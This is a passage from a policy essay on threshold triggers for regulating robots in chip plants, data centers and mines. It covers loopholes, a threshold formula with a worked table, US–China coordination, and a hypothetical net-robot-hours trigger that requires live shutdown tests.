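A cap on humanoids would have the same weakness, because companies could switch to wheeled robots or specialized machines. But proposing a measure can be useful even before anyone agrees on a limit, as OpenAI's release of its own data shows.

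### Gaming, delay and competition

A legal definition of "robot" would invite the evasion RAND warns about, where companies obey the wording of a ban but defeat its purpose. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, told the Commerce Department that humanoids rely on batteries and have the most complex computing systems of any robots, while industrial robots usually plug into a fixed supply and need much less computing. If a law defined robots by those features, a maker could avoid it by adding a power cable and moving the computing to the cloud.

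Counting parts might be harder to evade. Denain and Rivière identify precision reducers as the main part that could limit growth in robot production, so regulators could compare reducer sales with the number of robots companies report. This would work only until designers found a substitute for them. Measuring the work robots do, whatever their shape, would close more loopholes but require more inspection.

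A threshold could also trigger a rule too late. Suppose a government wants a rule in force by the time makers are producing *D* robots a year. If the rule comes into force *a* months after output crosses the threshold, and output doubles every *d* months, the threshold should be *D* / 2^(*a*/*d*). The table shows this threshold when *D* is 5 million.

| Time from crossing to enforcement | Threshold if output doubles every 6 months | Threshold if it doubles every 11 months |
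|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 310,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1 year | 1.25 million | 2.3 million |
| 3 months | 3.5 million | 4.1 million |

If a government waits until an indicator crosses its threshold to start drafting a law, it has to set the threshold very low to leave enough time, which would cause more false alarms. Passing the law in advance, to take effect only when the threshold is crossed, could cut the delay to a few months. The formula for setting the threshold would fail if growth suddenly sped up, but output can't rise far above its trend until new factories open, so a second trigger based on factory construction would give some protection.

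China makes most of the world's humanoid robots, which limits what other governments can do alone. An American cap on robot factories, for example, would affect few humanoids. The United States could still set conditions for selling or using robots on its territory, and RAND suggests holding foreign makers to the same standards as domestic ones. Such rules wouldn't stop China from automating its own chip plants and mines, so a limit on the whole AI production stack would need China's agreement. China might want something in return, such as limits on AI models, where the United States is ahead.

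Any serious restriction would also delay useful automation. Robots could care for elderly people and do dangerous work, and both countries expect labor shortages. This is a strong argument against an early production cap, but a much weaker one against reporting and shutdown tests, which cost little and let the robots keep working. RAND argues for starting on safety rules now, while robot designs are still cheap to change.

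### An illustrative trigger

The trigger below is a hypothetical example. It uses net robot hours, which are the hours robots work, multiplied by their speed relative to a person, minus the hours people spend controlling, assisting and supervising them. If a robot works 1,000 hours at half human speed and people spend 100 hours on those tasks (an operator share of 0.1), it contributes 400 net hours.

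| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Measure | Net hours worked each quarter by general-purpose robots in the country's chip plants, data centers, power stations and mines. Site owners report the figures within 30 days. |
| Threshold | 5 million net hours in each of two consecutive quarters, or one chip plant that runs for 30 days with nobody inside or in remote control and repairs its own faults. |
| Certifier | A safety agency independent of robot makers and users. It checks network logs and staff schedules at randomly chosen sites and publishes its decision within 30 days. |
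| Action | Within 90 days, each site must prove in a live test that people can shut down its robots. It must try software updates on a few robots before the rest, and keep enough trained people to do essential work without robots. |
| Appeals | A site owner can appeal to an independent panel, which must rule within 60 days. The action stays in force meanwhile. |
| Reversal | The rules end after four consecutive quarters below 4 million net hours with no new 30-day run, or after three years unless the legislature renews them. |

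Five million net hours a quarter is the work of about 10,000 full-time employees. Supplying those hours would take about 12,500 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year at half human speed with an operator share of 0.1. Makers sent perhaps 4,000 humanoids to factories and warehouses worldwide in the first half of 2026, so probably no country has crossed the threshold yet.

If net hours doubled every six months after the crossing, they would take a little over three years to reach the work of a million people. The rules would take effect within the first year. Because the threshold for ending the rules is lower than the one for starting them, a small fall in robot hours wouldn't switch them off and on again. If the alarm were false, the sites would have done some unneeded testing and training, but no robot would have stopped working for longer than a shutdown test.
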